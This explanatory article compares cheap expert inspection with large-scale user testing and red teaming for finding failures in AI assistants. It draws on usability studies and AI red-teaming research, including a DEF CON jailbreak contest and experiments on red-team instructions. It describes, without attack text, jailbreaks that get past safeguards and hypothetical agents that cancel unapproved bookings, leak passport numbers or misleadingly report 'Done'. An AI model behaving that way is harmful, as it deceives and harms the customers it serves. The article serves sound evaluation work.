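# Cheap expert inspection versus large-scale testing for finding AI failure modes

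## What are the methods, and what counts as finding a failure?

AI developers look for failures before release in two broad ways. They can have a few experts inspect the system, which takes days and costs little, or they can test it at scale, with many users or thousands of automated runs. Suppose an electricity supplier has a new chat assistant for its customers, three weeks until launch, and money for one serious round of testing. Two or three specialists could spend a few afternoons with the assistant and list its problems. The supplier could instead spend the same money on testing the assistant with several dozen customers, or on a large batch of scripted questions and some way of scoring the answers.

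Designers of ordinary software faced the same choice around 1990 and ran the earliest experiments on it. They worked with screens, menus and telephone voice systems, so their results may not apply to a system that composes its own replies.

### The methods

In *Getting Usability Used*, Nielsen defines inspection methods by their reliance on judgement. Evaluators examine a system and say what they think is wrong with it, without observing ordinary users. The best-known inspection method is heuristic evaluation, in which several evaluators independently check the system against a short list of design principles such as "prevent errors" or "speak the user's language". In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator follows one task and asks at each step whether a user would know what to do and understand the response. With the supplier's assistant, the task might be to submit a meter reading.

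User testing means observing representative users as they attempt set tasks, often while they say aloud what they are thinking. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, treated user testing and heuristic evaluation as two ways of debugging an interface. Each test user or evaluator yields a list of problems, and somebody merges the lists. Both methods produce the same kind of list, so researchers can compare the lists' length and quality. Field testing is less controlled. People use the system for ordinary or near-ordinary purposes, and researchers study what happens.

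AI developers have added red teaming and automated evaluations. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. People usually do this, but when a model does it, it is called automated red teaming. An automated evaluation runs a fixed set of inputs through a model, and a program or another model scores the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot that compared a fixed script, red teaming and field testing. For a meal-planning assistant, the script included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with a nut allergy. The red teamers tried to extract recipes with forbidden ingredients, and the field testers planned a meal around their own diets and preferences. Human annotators judged the dialogues, so tests with a fixed script don't always use automatic scoring.

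The phrase "red teaming" can mislead buyers because it refers to two different tests, and a company that commissions one will not get the other. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported from the DEF CON hacking conference that "AI red-teaming" had mostly come to mean giving a language model hostile prompts (written inputs). Security specialists still use the term in its older sense of attacking the networks and software around the model.

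### Where discount methods came from

Heuristic evaluation began as a way to improve what companies already did, which was to look at an interface and form an opinion. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) observed that most developers did not test with users because they lacked the time, expertise, inclination or "simply the tradition to do so". They cited a survey in which only 6% of Danish companies developing software had users think aloud, and none used any other empirical or formal method. Published guideline collections contained about a thousand rules, which intimidated developers. Nielsen and Molich instead used nine principles that could be taught in a single lecture.

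*Guerrilla HCI* (human-computer interaction; Nielsen, 1994) combined heuristic evaluation with simplified prototypes and small user tests, and called this "discount usability engineering". Discount methods therefore include some user testing, so the choice was never strictly between cheap inspection and expensive testing. Nielsen took a published estimate of $128,330 for usability work on a software project and reduced it, on paper, to $65,330. The savings included $17,600 from doing without a special video laboratory and $11,520 from testing three users instead of five, while an expert for a heuristic evaluation added $3,000. Nielsen argued for such cuts because a team that insists on the best method may end up using none.

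Companies took up the idea quickly. Nielsen surveyed people who had attended a 1993 course on inspection methods, and 42 of the 81 who received the questionnaire replied. In the seven or eight months since the course, half of the respondents had used heuristic evaluation, 55% had run user tests, and 19% had used the cognitive walkthrough. In explaining their choices, they most often mentioned the quality of the information a method gave, then time and money, then the skill it required. They had all chosen to attend a course taught by one of the inventors, so the figures are a poor guide to the industry at large. Even in this group, only 24% of those who did heuristic evaluations did them as taught, and only 35% used the recommended three to five evaluators, so what a company calls a heuristic evaluation may be one person's informal opinion.

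### A failure mode and a single bad output

To count what a method finds, we first have to decide what counts as one finding. This is fairly easy for a fixed interface, where a confusing label is present for every user, even if it doesn't confuse all of them. It is harder for a language model, which usually picks its words partly at random and so can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. A single bad answer is at most evidence of a failure mode, which is a recurring way in which the system goes wrong, such as quoting the old tariff whenever a customer mentions moving house.

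*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a contest at DEF CON in August 2024 in which 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The judges' most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave one example of a known kind of failure without demonstrating a systematic flaw. One security engineer submitted a series of jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards by concealing their purpose. The judges thought a single successful prompt might point to a general weakness or might only reflect which attempts the engineer had selected. They introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and $500 awards for systematic demonstrations. After a day they closed the $50 tier to jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. The engineer learned to demonstrate systematic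 flaws and won $2,350.

Finding a failure also requires knowing what the system is for. CSET observed that there was no standard definition of a flaw in a model, and the organisers defined one as behaviour that significantly violated OLMo's model card, the document describing how the model should behave. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Participants could take the model card to mean that OLMo was intended for this use, so the developers amended it to exclude legal advice. OLMo's behaviour did not change, but it no longer violated the model card. Similarly, whether the supplier's assistant fails by giving an opinion on a disputed bill depends on what the supplier has told its customers to expect.

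### From "does it happen?" to "how often?"

Customers can type anything, so no test covers all the inputs, and because replies vary, one run does not settle what a given input will produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with the elicitation probability of a query: the chance that one output sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that many queries have a small probability above zero, including jailbreaks that appear not to work. If a system receives *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

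1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If a behaviour has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing on each query, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a million customer queries are almost certain to. Gaps of this size between testing and use are normal. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models receive billions a day. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a study of algorithms that search for rare behaviours, adds that released models receive more varied inputs than tests contain. The rarer a behaviour is, the less practical it is to sample until an example appears.

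Two assistants with the same failure rate can need different kinds of testing. Suppose each fails on one query in a thousand. The predictable one always fails on a certain rare kind of question and never otherwise. The erratic one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any question. Asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a 63% chance of catching either fault. Asking ten questions a hundred times each also gives 63% for the erratic assistant, but only about 1% for the predictable one. Repeating a prompt, as the DEF CON organisers advised, is therefore the right way to measure how often a known failure recurs, but a poor way to discover failures that depend on an unusual input. An expert who guesses the unusual question can expose the predictable assistant in one attempt, but expertise is little help with the erratic one, which has to be tested with many queries.

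### Hits, misses and false alarms

Cockton and Woolrych (2002), in *Sale Must End*, objected that the case for discount methods had to include the cost of their errors. They compare two sets of problems: those that evaluators predicted, and those that came out of empirical testing. A hit is in both sets. A miss is a real problem that the evaluators did not predict, and a false alarm is a predicted problem that turns out not to trouble anyone. Their example of a false alarm is a misleading message in a status bar that users never read. From a 1997 paper by Sears they take three measures:

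- Thoroughness = hits / (hits + misses)
- Validity = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- Effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

Thoroughness is the share of real problems that a method finds, and validity is the share of its reported problems that are real. People who work on search engines call these recall and precision.

Suppose the supplier's assistant has exactly 20 real failure modes, though no team would know this. Method A produces a long list of reported problems and method B a short one.

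| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported problems | 40 | 10 |
| Hits | 16 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 24 | 2 |
| Thoroughness | 16/20 = 0.80 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Validity | 16/40 = 0.40 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Effectiveness | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The two methods are equally effective by this measure, but few managers would be indifferent between them. Method A gives the team 24 false alarms to deal with during triage, the work of checking, merging and ranking reports before anyone fixes anything. Method B leaves 12 failure modes for customers to discover. Cockton and Woolrych note that the harm from a miss depends on the business. It can be fatal for an online shop, whereas people who have already bought a piece of software tend to struggle on with it. The product of the two scores doesn't account for that difference or for severity, so dangerous advice about a damaged cable counts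 the same as a clumsy greeting.

### The missing list of real problems

All the scores in the table depend on the assumption that there are 20 real failure modes and that somebody knows which they are. Usability researchers never had such a list either. Nielsen and Molich drew up their own for each of four interfaces and had to revise it every time because the evaluators found problems that weren't on it. So they wrote of "known" problems. They also noted that a weakness in a design may never bother a particular user. A user test gives a more independent standard, but an incomplete one. In a test of an office software package that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which appeared with only one user. More users would probably have revealed more problems.

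An incomplete list can bias the scores towards one method, which is worse than making them imprecise. Suppose the supplier runs a user test, finds ten of the 20 failure modes and treats those ten as the full list. All eight of method B's hits are among the ten, because B happens to find the same kinds of problem as a user test, but only eight of method A's 16 are. Both methods now score 0.80 on thoroughness. Method B keeps its validity of 0.80, but method A's falls to 8/40, or 0.20, because half of its genuine finds count as false alarms. When thoroughness and validity are multiplied, B now leads by 0.64 to 0.16, although the two methods tied when scored against all 20 failure modes.

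Other stand-ins for the list of real faults also have defects. If the list is everything that either method reported, no report can count as a false alarm, so both methods get a perfect validity of 1. Planting faults in the system gives a complete list of the planted ones, but the scores then depend on how closely those faults resemble natural ones.

The list of an AI system's failure modes has no natural end, because the possible inputs have none. Its length also depends on how coarsely people sort failures, so forty successful jailbreaks might count as forty failure modes or one. Judges cannot always classify the instances. Annotators in NIST's pilot answered "unable to determine" in 111 of one set of 741 judgements on whether a dialogue had broken a rule about what the application may share or withhold. The list also belongs to one configuration of the system. McGregor and colleagues report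 that judges processing reports at DEF CON discovered that the connection between OLMo and its separate safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier.

A team can confirm some reported failures without a master list by running them again to see whether they recur. A failure that does not recur may still be real, because one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each run will stay hidden through a hundred repeats about nine times out of ten. The team can therefore roughly estimate a method's validity on its own system. It cannot rerun failures that the method missed, so it can judge thoroughness only against the failures other methods have found.

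## How do experts inspect an AI system, and do checklists help?

Experts who inspect a system usually work from something written, such as a list of principles for a heuristic evaluation, a set of questions about each step of a task for a cognitive walkthrough, or a brief for a red-team exercise. Suppose a travel company has built an AI agent that searches for flights and hotels, books them with a customer's stored card and can cancel them. Three inspectors have two days, a test account and some invented bookings. They could use any of these methods, and each would find different faults in the agent. It is less clear how much the findings would depend on the written aid and how much on the inspectors using it.

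### Heuristic evaluation

DePaul University's *Heuristic Evaluation*, a page of course notes, divides the method into four steps. The organiser gathers three or four evaluators and works out who will use the system and in what context. Each evaluator applies the heuristics alone, then the team consolidates and ranks the findings. Nielsen explains in *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation* that the method needs several people because one person will never find every problem and different people find different ones.

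*Heuristic Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Langevin, Lordon and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical inspection by a single evaluator. Each evaluator read a description of the system and a scenario for its use, went through the interface several times and listed the problems they found. They explained each problem, named at least one related heuristic and rated the problem's severity from 0 to 4, based on how badly it limited people's ability to use the system. The evaluators had an hour. *Overview of Heuristic Evaluation* warns that the small, simple data samples evaluators like to use can hide serious problems. Testing the travel agent with a customer who has two bookings in the same city, under two spellings of a surname, would reveal more than testing it with a customer who has one tidy reservation.

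The organiser has to decide how much to tell the evaluators. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, point out that a designer who explains every screen helps the evaluators past problems that would stop a real user, but if the designer explains nothing, evaluators may not understand a complex system well enough to judge it. Experienced developers compromise by giving a brief introduction. The organiser also has to choose the evaluators. In Lauesen and Musgrove's experience, usability specialists report the most potential problems, while fellow developers dwell on technical details and propose changes instead of saying what is wrong.

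Teams easily underestimate the work of merging the lists. The simplest rule is to keep everything that anyone reported, but Cockton and Woolrych note that this keeps false alarms as well as real problems, even when only one evaluator reported them. Voting doesn't solve this. In their data, 13 predictions each came from a single analyst. Nine were false alarms and four were real problems, yet deleting all 13 would have lowered both thoroughness and validity. They trust discussion more, but it takes time and skill, which reduces the savings that made the method attractive. Lauesen and Musgrove report that, for the same reason, teams rarely negotiate a list that every evaluator accepts. Teams also need to discuss severity ratings, since evaluators often rate the same problem very differently.

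Suppose an evaluator asks the travel agent to cancel one night of a three-night hotel stay, and the agent cancels all three nights and replies "Done". An evaluator using Nielsen's ten heuristics could file this under error prevention (the agent did not ask for confirmation), user control and freedom (it offers no way to undo the cancellation) or visibility of system status (the customer can't tell from "Done" what happened). Three evaluators might well choose three different headings, and whoever merges their lists must notice that the entries describe one failure mode.

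### Heuristics written for AI

Nielsen's heuristics include consistency and error prevention. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) observe that AI features have trouble with both because their behaviour varies and they often make errors. The team, mostly at Microsoft, collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research, and sorted them into 35 concepts. They dropped those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven members of the team tested these on 13 products, then merged, split and deleted guidelines until they had 18.

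The guidelines are ordered by when a customer would need them. At the start, the system should make clear what it can do and how well. During use, it should time its services to suit the user's task and avoid reinforcing social biases. When it goes wrong, it should be easy to correct or dismiss, explain its actions, and do less or ask a question if it is unsure what the user wants. Over time, it should remember recent interactions, adapt cautiously and tell users about changes. The guideline about uncertainty fits the hotel case better than anything in Nielsen's list. A customer who writes "cancel Friday at the hotel" could mean one night or the whole stay, so the agent should have asked which one.

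Amershi and colleagues tested the guidelines with 49 design practitioners, each of whom examined an AI feature, such as route planning or music recommendations, in one of 20 popular products. For each guideline, participants looked for places where the product followed it and places where it did not. After the researchers removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. This is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to many kinds of product, but it does not show that they help people find more problems, because no group worked without them or with a different list. The task also asked for examples of each guideline and paid slightly more for examples with screenshots, so participants were likely to report many.

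Some guidelines are hard to apply in a short inspection. Participants said they could not easily judge in one session whether a product adapted cautiously or limited its services when in doubt. Two days of inspecting the travel agent would not show how next month's model update will change its bookings. Product teams can also use the guidelines before there is anything to inspect. Microsoft's web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* offers a library of design examples and a workbook for choosing which guidelines to apply.

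Langevin and colleagues ran the comparison that Amershi and colleagues did not. They drew 131 design suggestions from 56 papers on chatbots and voice assistants, asked nine experts to rate a draft list, and arrived at 11 heuristics, most of them adapted from Nielsen's. Two notable additions are "context preservation", which covers whether the system keeps track of what the conversation is about, and "trustworthiness", which covers whether it protects users' data, tells them the truth and avoids posing as a human. For the travel agent, an evaluator using context preservation would check whether the agent forgets the dates when a customer switches from Lisbon to Porto halfway through. Under trustworthiness, the evaluator would check what happens to the passport numbers.

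In each trial, one group used the new list and another used Nielsen's. The systems were a voice assistant for reading and sending workplace messages, and a chatbot that asked hospital emergency patients about their housing, work and health. The new list did better on the voice assistant and worse on the chatbot. The researchers revised the list and tested it on the chatbot again with new evaluators.

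| Trial | Evaluators counted per group | Known problems | Found with the new list | Found with Nielsen's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 6 | 42 | 30 | 23 |
| Chatbot, first version of the list | 6 | 53 | 23 | 29 |
| Chatbot, revised list | 4 | 63 | 35 | 28 |

The trial in the last row gave the new list an advantage, so the result of 56% against 44% may overstate how much the list helps. It had been reworded to cover problems that its earlier users had missed. For example, it mentions "an appropriate voice" because one evaluator with Nielsen's list had complained about the chatbot's robotic voice. The researchers then tested the revised list on the same chatbot, so it may simply fit that chatbot well. The groups were also tiny, and the people with the new list rated their own experience of heuristic evaluation higher, at 3.75 out of 5 against 2.75. In the first two trials,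 the researchers counted only the six evaluators in each group who had found the most problems.

The problems that only the new-list group reported were mostly minor, with an average severity of 1.8 out of 4, against 2.4 for problems that both groups reported. Still, the new-list group found six severe problems that the other group missed, while the other group found three that the new-list group missed. Nobody watched users in any of the trials. The known problems were those that the evaluators and researchers had reported, minus obvious misunderstandings, so the comparison provides little evidence about false alarms. The chatbot gave patients predefined answers to choose from, so it is a weak substitute for an agent that may make up information, such as a refund policy.

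### Cognitive walkthrough

A walkthrough replaces the list of principles with a path. Jacobsen and John (1999), in *A Tale of Two Critics*, set out the procedure in two phases. In preparation, the analyst chooses tasks, describes what a user can be expected to know, and writes down the correct action at each step and the response the system should give. The analyst then takes the actions one by one and asks four questions:

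1. Will the user be aiming for what this step achieves?
2. Will the user notice that the action is possible?
3. Will the user see that the action leads to the aim?
4. After the action, will the user be able to tell that things are moving forward?

The analyst must support each yes or no answer with a believable story about why the user would succeed or fail. Each failure story is a predicted problem.

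Suppose a customer of the travel company wants to fly home a day later and keep the outbound flight. On this fare, the airline will reprice the whole ticket if either leg changes. For the first question, the analyst might write that customers don't know this, so they wouldn't think to ask for the new total. For the second, the analyst might note that an empty text box doesn't show customers that the agent can hold a fare for an hour while they decide. For the third, the problem might be a button labelled "Rebook trip", which a customer might avoid for fear of losing the outbound flight. For the fourth, it might be that the agent says it has taken care of everything while the airline is still processing the request, so the customer can't tell which return flight is booked. An evaluator who judges the agent's screens one at a time could easily miss the repricing problem, because no single screen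 causes it.

The method fits a fixed interface better than an AI agent. It requires the analyst to write down the system's response in advance, but the travel agent may ask a question on one run and book immediately on the next. The analyst then has to walk through several plausible responses or use only the one the designers hoped for. Jacobsen and John mention an earlier proposal that analysts also walk through recovery from errors, which would help here. For an agent that can make cancellations, I expect recovery to matter more than the case where everything goes well.

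Jacobsen and John's case study followed two novices, a computer science researcher and a computer facilities manager, who applied the method to the written specification of a program for building multimedia teaching material. They spent 22 and 25 hours on the analysis. One found 46 problems and the other found seven, with only three in common. When each named the three most important things to fix, none of their choices matched. This is an extreme case of the evaluator effect, the tendency of different evaluators to report different problems in the same system. Two people are too few to show how large the gap usually is, but the case shows that a strict procedure doesn't necessarily remove it. For instance, the method gives no help with choosing tasks. The analyst who found 46 problems also found 20 of them outside the walkthrough itself, in ways such as reading the specification.

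### Red teaming from a question bank

In heuristic evaluations and walkthroughs, experts usually imagine a customer who wants the system to work, whereas a red team tries to make it fail. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six publicly reported red-teaming exercises and a large body of research, and found no agreement on what an exercise should cover, how to run it or what counts as success. They therefore proposed a set of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

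Before the exercise starts, the organisers establish which version of the system they are testing and which safeguards are in place. They decide whether they want a few examples of weaknesses, a broad survey or an assessment of one particular risk, and what would count as success. They also ask what the team might miss because of its make-up. During the exercise, they ask what time, computing power, instructions, model access and automated tools the testers have, and whether these resources resemble those of a real adversary. Afterwards, they record what the exercise cost, who may read the findings, who has to fix the faults and how to tell whether a fix has worked.

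The travel company might test the release version, with its real permissions but invented bookings, and count an attack as successful whenever the agent takes an action that the account holder has not approved. The red team would then try to make the agent cancel another customer's flight, reveal a passport number or spend more than the customer allowed. A usability specialist who plays an honest customer is unlikely to find any of these faults. The red team has little reason to report the unhelpful "Done", because the agent gives that reply without being attacked.

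The question bank helps organisers plan an exercise, but it does not suggest what a red teamer should try. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers with limited time tended to concentrate on risks where they could easily get a harmful answer, so harder areas may have gone untested. Subject experts had more time and explored their chosen risks in more detail. The question bank requires organisers to write down the time limit and the team's likely blind spots, which may help them spot this problem in advance. But Feffer and colleagues left evaluation of the question bank to future research, so its effect on the number of failures found is unknown.

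### Does the list do the work?

Cockton and Woolrych checked whether analysts had really used the heuristics they cited. Their training materials included questions for deciding when each heuristic applied, and they used these to judge the analysts' reports. In 69% of the predictions, the cited heuristic did not suit the problem. Thoroughness depended mostly on the skill of each group of analysts. Cockton and Woolrych concluded that the analysts had found the problems largely by common sense, and had sometimes added a heuristic afterwards to justify their predictions. The real problems to which analysts had correctly applied a heuristic tended to be minor or rare.

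The list may have been useful despite the 69%. An analyst might read "prevent errors", look harder at a date field, notice something confusing and then file it under "consistency". The list would have prompted the discovery even though the label was wrong. To measure the list's contribution, researchers would need to compare analysts who used it with equally skilled analysts who worked without one, and the 69% does not come from such a comparison. The mislabelling is still harmful, because a developer who reads the wrong diagnosis may choose the wrong repair.

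Other studies also suggest that good evaluators find problems their lists don't cover. One of Langevin and colleagues' evaluators, using Nielsen's heuristics, invented new headings for four of 12 problems, including overlapping audio and a lack of confidentiality. Another wrote "no heuristic" beside three of six problems. In Amershi and colleagues' study, two participants considered the same guideline about social bias for a navigation product. One thought the product could not be biased, while the other noticed that it offered no way to set a walking speed and so was designed as if its users were healthy.

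A checklist can also produce too many suggestions. Lauesen and Musgrove applied nine heuristics to one error message in an old version of Microsoft Word, which rejected "0.5 lines" without telling the user to type "0.5 li". The heuristics yielded several potential problems and suggestions, from an obscure label to a missing button. Lauesen and Musgrove think that doing this for every detail of an interface would take a long time and give the designer far too many suggestions. The simple fix they preferred, adding an example of what to type to the error message, came from an extra rule that Lauesen had added to the nine. They also doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of the rules, since evaluators cannot avoid using their own judgement while applying them.

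The best evidence for checklists comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a study of early language software that included a group without a list. It introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models that is built around a grid. The rows are abilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events. The columns are kinds of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should push the output in a known direction. A software tool turns a sentence template into many test cases.

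Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience of language software two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of abilities to test, and six received the descriptions and a template tool.

| Average per participant | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
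| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for most of the gain. Participants who had it wrote more tests, and roughly 54% of those tests exposed a bug, compared with 38% for the unaided group. These results are tentative because the groups were small, only one participant had worked on this task before, and the participants judged for themselves which bugs were worth fixing, although a separate rater produced nearly the same totals. A "bug" here is a test that revealed a serious fault, so two tests of one weakness could count twice, and the figures only roughly indicate the number of failure modes.

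Experienced testers seem to benefit as well. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model that classified text as positive or negative. The model was already in use by customers, and the team had tested it extensively. Using the grid, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they had not known about. They also thought of tests that the researchers had not, such as hashtags with several words run together. There was no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the tests, so part of the benefit may have come from five hours of concentrated attention.

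Some of the models failed on "The food is not poor". Current systems no longer have these bugs, but the contrast with the 69% finding is still useful. Cockton and Woolrych complained that no discount method takes analysts systematically through a system, so analysts sample tasks or features roughly at random. CheckList shows testers where to look, whereas "Be consistent" helps them judge something they are already looking at, and experienced evaluators may need less help with judging. If this explanation is right, the travel company's inspectors would gain more from a list of situations than from a list of general principles. The situations might include overnight flights, infants without seats, expired cards, split payments and the cancellation of one leg of a trip.

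### What red-team instructions change

A red team's instructions can also work as a checklist, since they name a risk and may add definitions or examples. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, the precision of the risk and the definition of harm. Some contained little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others included taxonomies of harm. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same harm with very different instructions.

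The researchers then ran an experiment with models as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red teamers and adapted each to three risks (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instruction sets. For each set, one attacking model produced 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five target models, making 22,500 attempts. They removed failed responses, leaving 20,812 for analysis. Another model judged whether each response was harmful enough for the attempt to count as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

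The success rate was 0.217 when the instructions contained worked examples and 0.144 when they did not. Instructions that defined harm had a lower rate (0.151) than those that did not (0.187). Short and long instructions had rates of 0.180 and 0.192, compared with 0.149 for medium ones. Instructions that described the risk most specifically had the highest success rate for psychological harm, while the broadest instructions did best for physical harm and autonomy.

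Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much an attack's success depended on the risk the organisers named and on the target model. A typical change of risk shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model shifted them by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, those factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. The estimates are based on only three risks and five models, so the small difference between them means little. But they suggest that a low success rate may reflect the risk the organisers named as well as how robust the model is.

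The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than twenty thousand attempts would suggest, because they rest on only five sets of instructions. The researchers deliberately varied the risk and its precision, but the examples and definitions came with the original sets. A set that contained examples also differed from the others in wording, structure and rules, and any of these could have contributed to the gap.

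We also don't know whether people would react as the models did. Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a leading commercial model as attacker and then as target, and the main patterns held. But they suggest that definitions had their effect because a formal statement of the harm may trigger a safety refusal. A definition is more likely to help a human red teamer understand the assignment than to make them refuse it. The effect of examples may carry over to people better, since people copy patterns too.

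However, copying examples can narrow the range of failures a red team finds. If the travel company's instructions include an example in which the agent reveals a passport number, the team may succeed more often but keep finding that same failure mode. The experiment measured the share of successful attempts, which can rise while the variety of failures falls. Feffer and colleagues make the related point that an exercise cannot establish the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned. If the company asks its red team only about fraud, a lack of reports about stranded passengers doesn't show whether the agent strands them.

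## How much did inspection find when it was compared with user testing?

The trials of heuristics and checklists mostly compared inspectors with other inspectors, so they could not show how many of the reported problems would trouble a user. That requires both inspecting a product and testing it with users, which several teams did from 1991 onwards. They all studied ordinary software, and their results conflict. In the best-known experiment, inspectors found more than three times as many problems as a user test did, but a year later another team reported nearly the reverse.

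### Four methods on one product

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four ways of evaluating HP-VUE, a Hewlett-Packard program that gave UNIX computers a graphical interface for managing files and starting applications. The company had not yet released this version, but it had already fixed some problems in earlier ones. The researchers wanted conditions close to those of a real product evaluation, so they accepted that the groups would differ in several ways.

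Four specialists in human-computer interaction did what the researchers called a heuristic evaluation. They had two weeks to fit it around their other work and decided how long to spend. The user testing results came from the company's own test, in which a professional tester observed six regular PC users who did not know UNIX. These six spent about three hours learning HP-VUE and two hours on ten tasks. A team of three software engineers checked the program against 62 of the company's design guidelines, and another team of three did a cognitive walkthrough of tasks the researchers had chosen.

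The evaluators submitted 268 reports. Three raters discarded 45 of them, for instance because the fault was in UNIX itself, the evaluator had misunderstood something, or nobody could reproduce the problem. Merging duplicates within each group left 206 problems. Seven people then rated each problem's severity from 1 (trivial) to 9 (critical).

| | Heuristic evaluation | User testing | Guidelines | Cognitive walkthrough |
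|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 105 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| Among the most severe third | 28 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Among the least severe third | 52 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Evaluators' hours | 35 | 199 | 86 | 43 |
| Severity found per hour | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For the last row, Jeffries and colleagues divided the total severity rating of the problems each group found by the hours its evaluators spent, including time to learn the method and the program. Rounding makes user testing look better than it was. The problems it found totaled 133 points in 199 hours, or about 0.7 points an hour, so the inspectors' lead was more than 18 to 1.

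The inspectors also found the largest number of severe problems, but a developer would have had to pick these out of a long list. About a quarter of the inspectors' problems fell in the most severe third, and half fell in the least severe third. Of the 31 problems found in the user test, 18 were in the most severe third and only two in the least severe. A team with time for a dozen repairs might prefer the shorter list. However, the raters could often recognise problems from the user test, because the tester used phrases such as "users had trouble". Jeffries and colleagues thought this might have raised those problems' ratings.

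The methods also found different kinds of problems. About a quarter of all the problems were inconsistencies between parts of the program, compared with only 6% of the problems found in the user test. People working through ten tasks have few chances to notice inconsistencies between distant screens. But the user test did reveal that anyone who deleted their home directory could not log in again, because one of the six users deleted theirs by accident. Jeffries and colleagues found it hard to imagine a guideline or walkthrough task that would expose this fault unless somebody had written it with the fault in mind.

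The three engineers in the guidelines group found only 13 of their 35 problems by applying a guideline, which is further evidence on whether the list itself is what helps people find problems. The engineers noticed most of the other 22 along the way or remembered them from earlier use of HP-VUE, which two of them already knew well.

The total of 206 counts a problem once for each group that reported it, so a problem that all four groups reported counts four times. The table therefore doesn't show whether the inspectors found nearly all of the user test's 31 problems or hardly any.

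### Results that conflict

Karat, Campbell and Fiegel compared user testing with walkthroughs at IBM in 1992. Of their 48 participants, 12 took part in user tests, 12 did walkthroughs alone and 24 did them in pairs. Each participant evaluated one of two office packages. Every session lasted three hours and included free exploration and nine set tasks, and those doing walkthroughs also had a short list of guidelines. The user tests found the most problems, including some fairly severe ones that the walkthroughs missed, and took no more time per problem than the walkthroughs did.

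*Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998), a critical review of five such experiments, reports that user testing found 21 significant problem areas across the two packages that the walkthroughs missed, while the walkthroughs found three that user testing missed. On these figures, a company that had run the user tests would have gained little from adding walkthroughs, although Karat and colleagues had concluded that the methods complement each other.

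The choice of people may explain much of the conflict. At Hewlett-Packard, Jeffries and colleagues used specialists for both the inspection and the user test, and let the inspectors explore the program for as long as they liked. At IBM, two specialists ran the user tests, but a mixture of users, developers and specialists did the walkthroughs in a fixed time.

Desurvire, Kondziela and Atwood (1992), in *What is gained and lost when using methods other than empirical testing*, had already noticed that Jeffries and colleagues gave heuristic evaluation to experts and the walkthrough to system designers. In their own experiment, specialists, software developers and non-experts, in groups of three, each tried both methods on paper flowcharts of six tasks. The researchers compared the problems each group predicted with those that 18 users had with a prototype.

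*To Inspect or to Test?* (Nakamura, Marques and colleagues, 2020) reports that the experts predicted 44% of the problems found by user testing when they used heuristic evaluation and 28% when they used the walkthrough. Designers predicted 16% and non-experts 8%. These percentages measure thoroughness, with the user test as the standard. But each group had only three people, and the same three developers used both methods, so they already knew the system the second time. Gray and Salzman think nothing can safely be concluded from the experiment.

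Inspectors again found far more problems in a larger and more recent study, *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods* (Maguire and Isherwood, 2019). Sixteen people with some background in usability inspected a shopping site and an airline site, while 16 ordinary users tried set tasks on both. The inspectors found 166 distinct problems, compared with 36 from user testing. Those from user testing were slightly more severe on average, at 2.02 against 1.71 on Nielsen's severity scale.

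Maguire and Isherwood also report that 9% of all the problems, or about 17, appeared on both lists. The inspectors therefore found roughly half of the user test's problems, while only about a tenth of the inspectors' own problems turned up in the user test. The other nine-tenths may still be real problems, because the inspectors explored the sites freely, whereas the users kept to their tasks and may never have seen many of the pages that the inspectors criticised.

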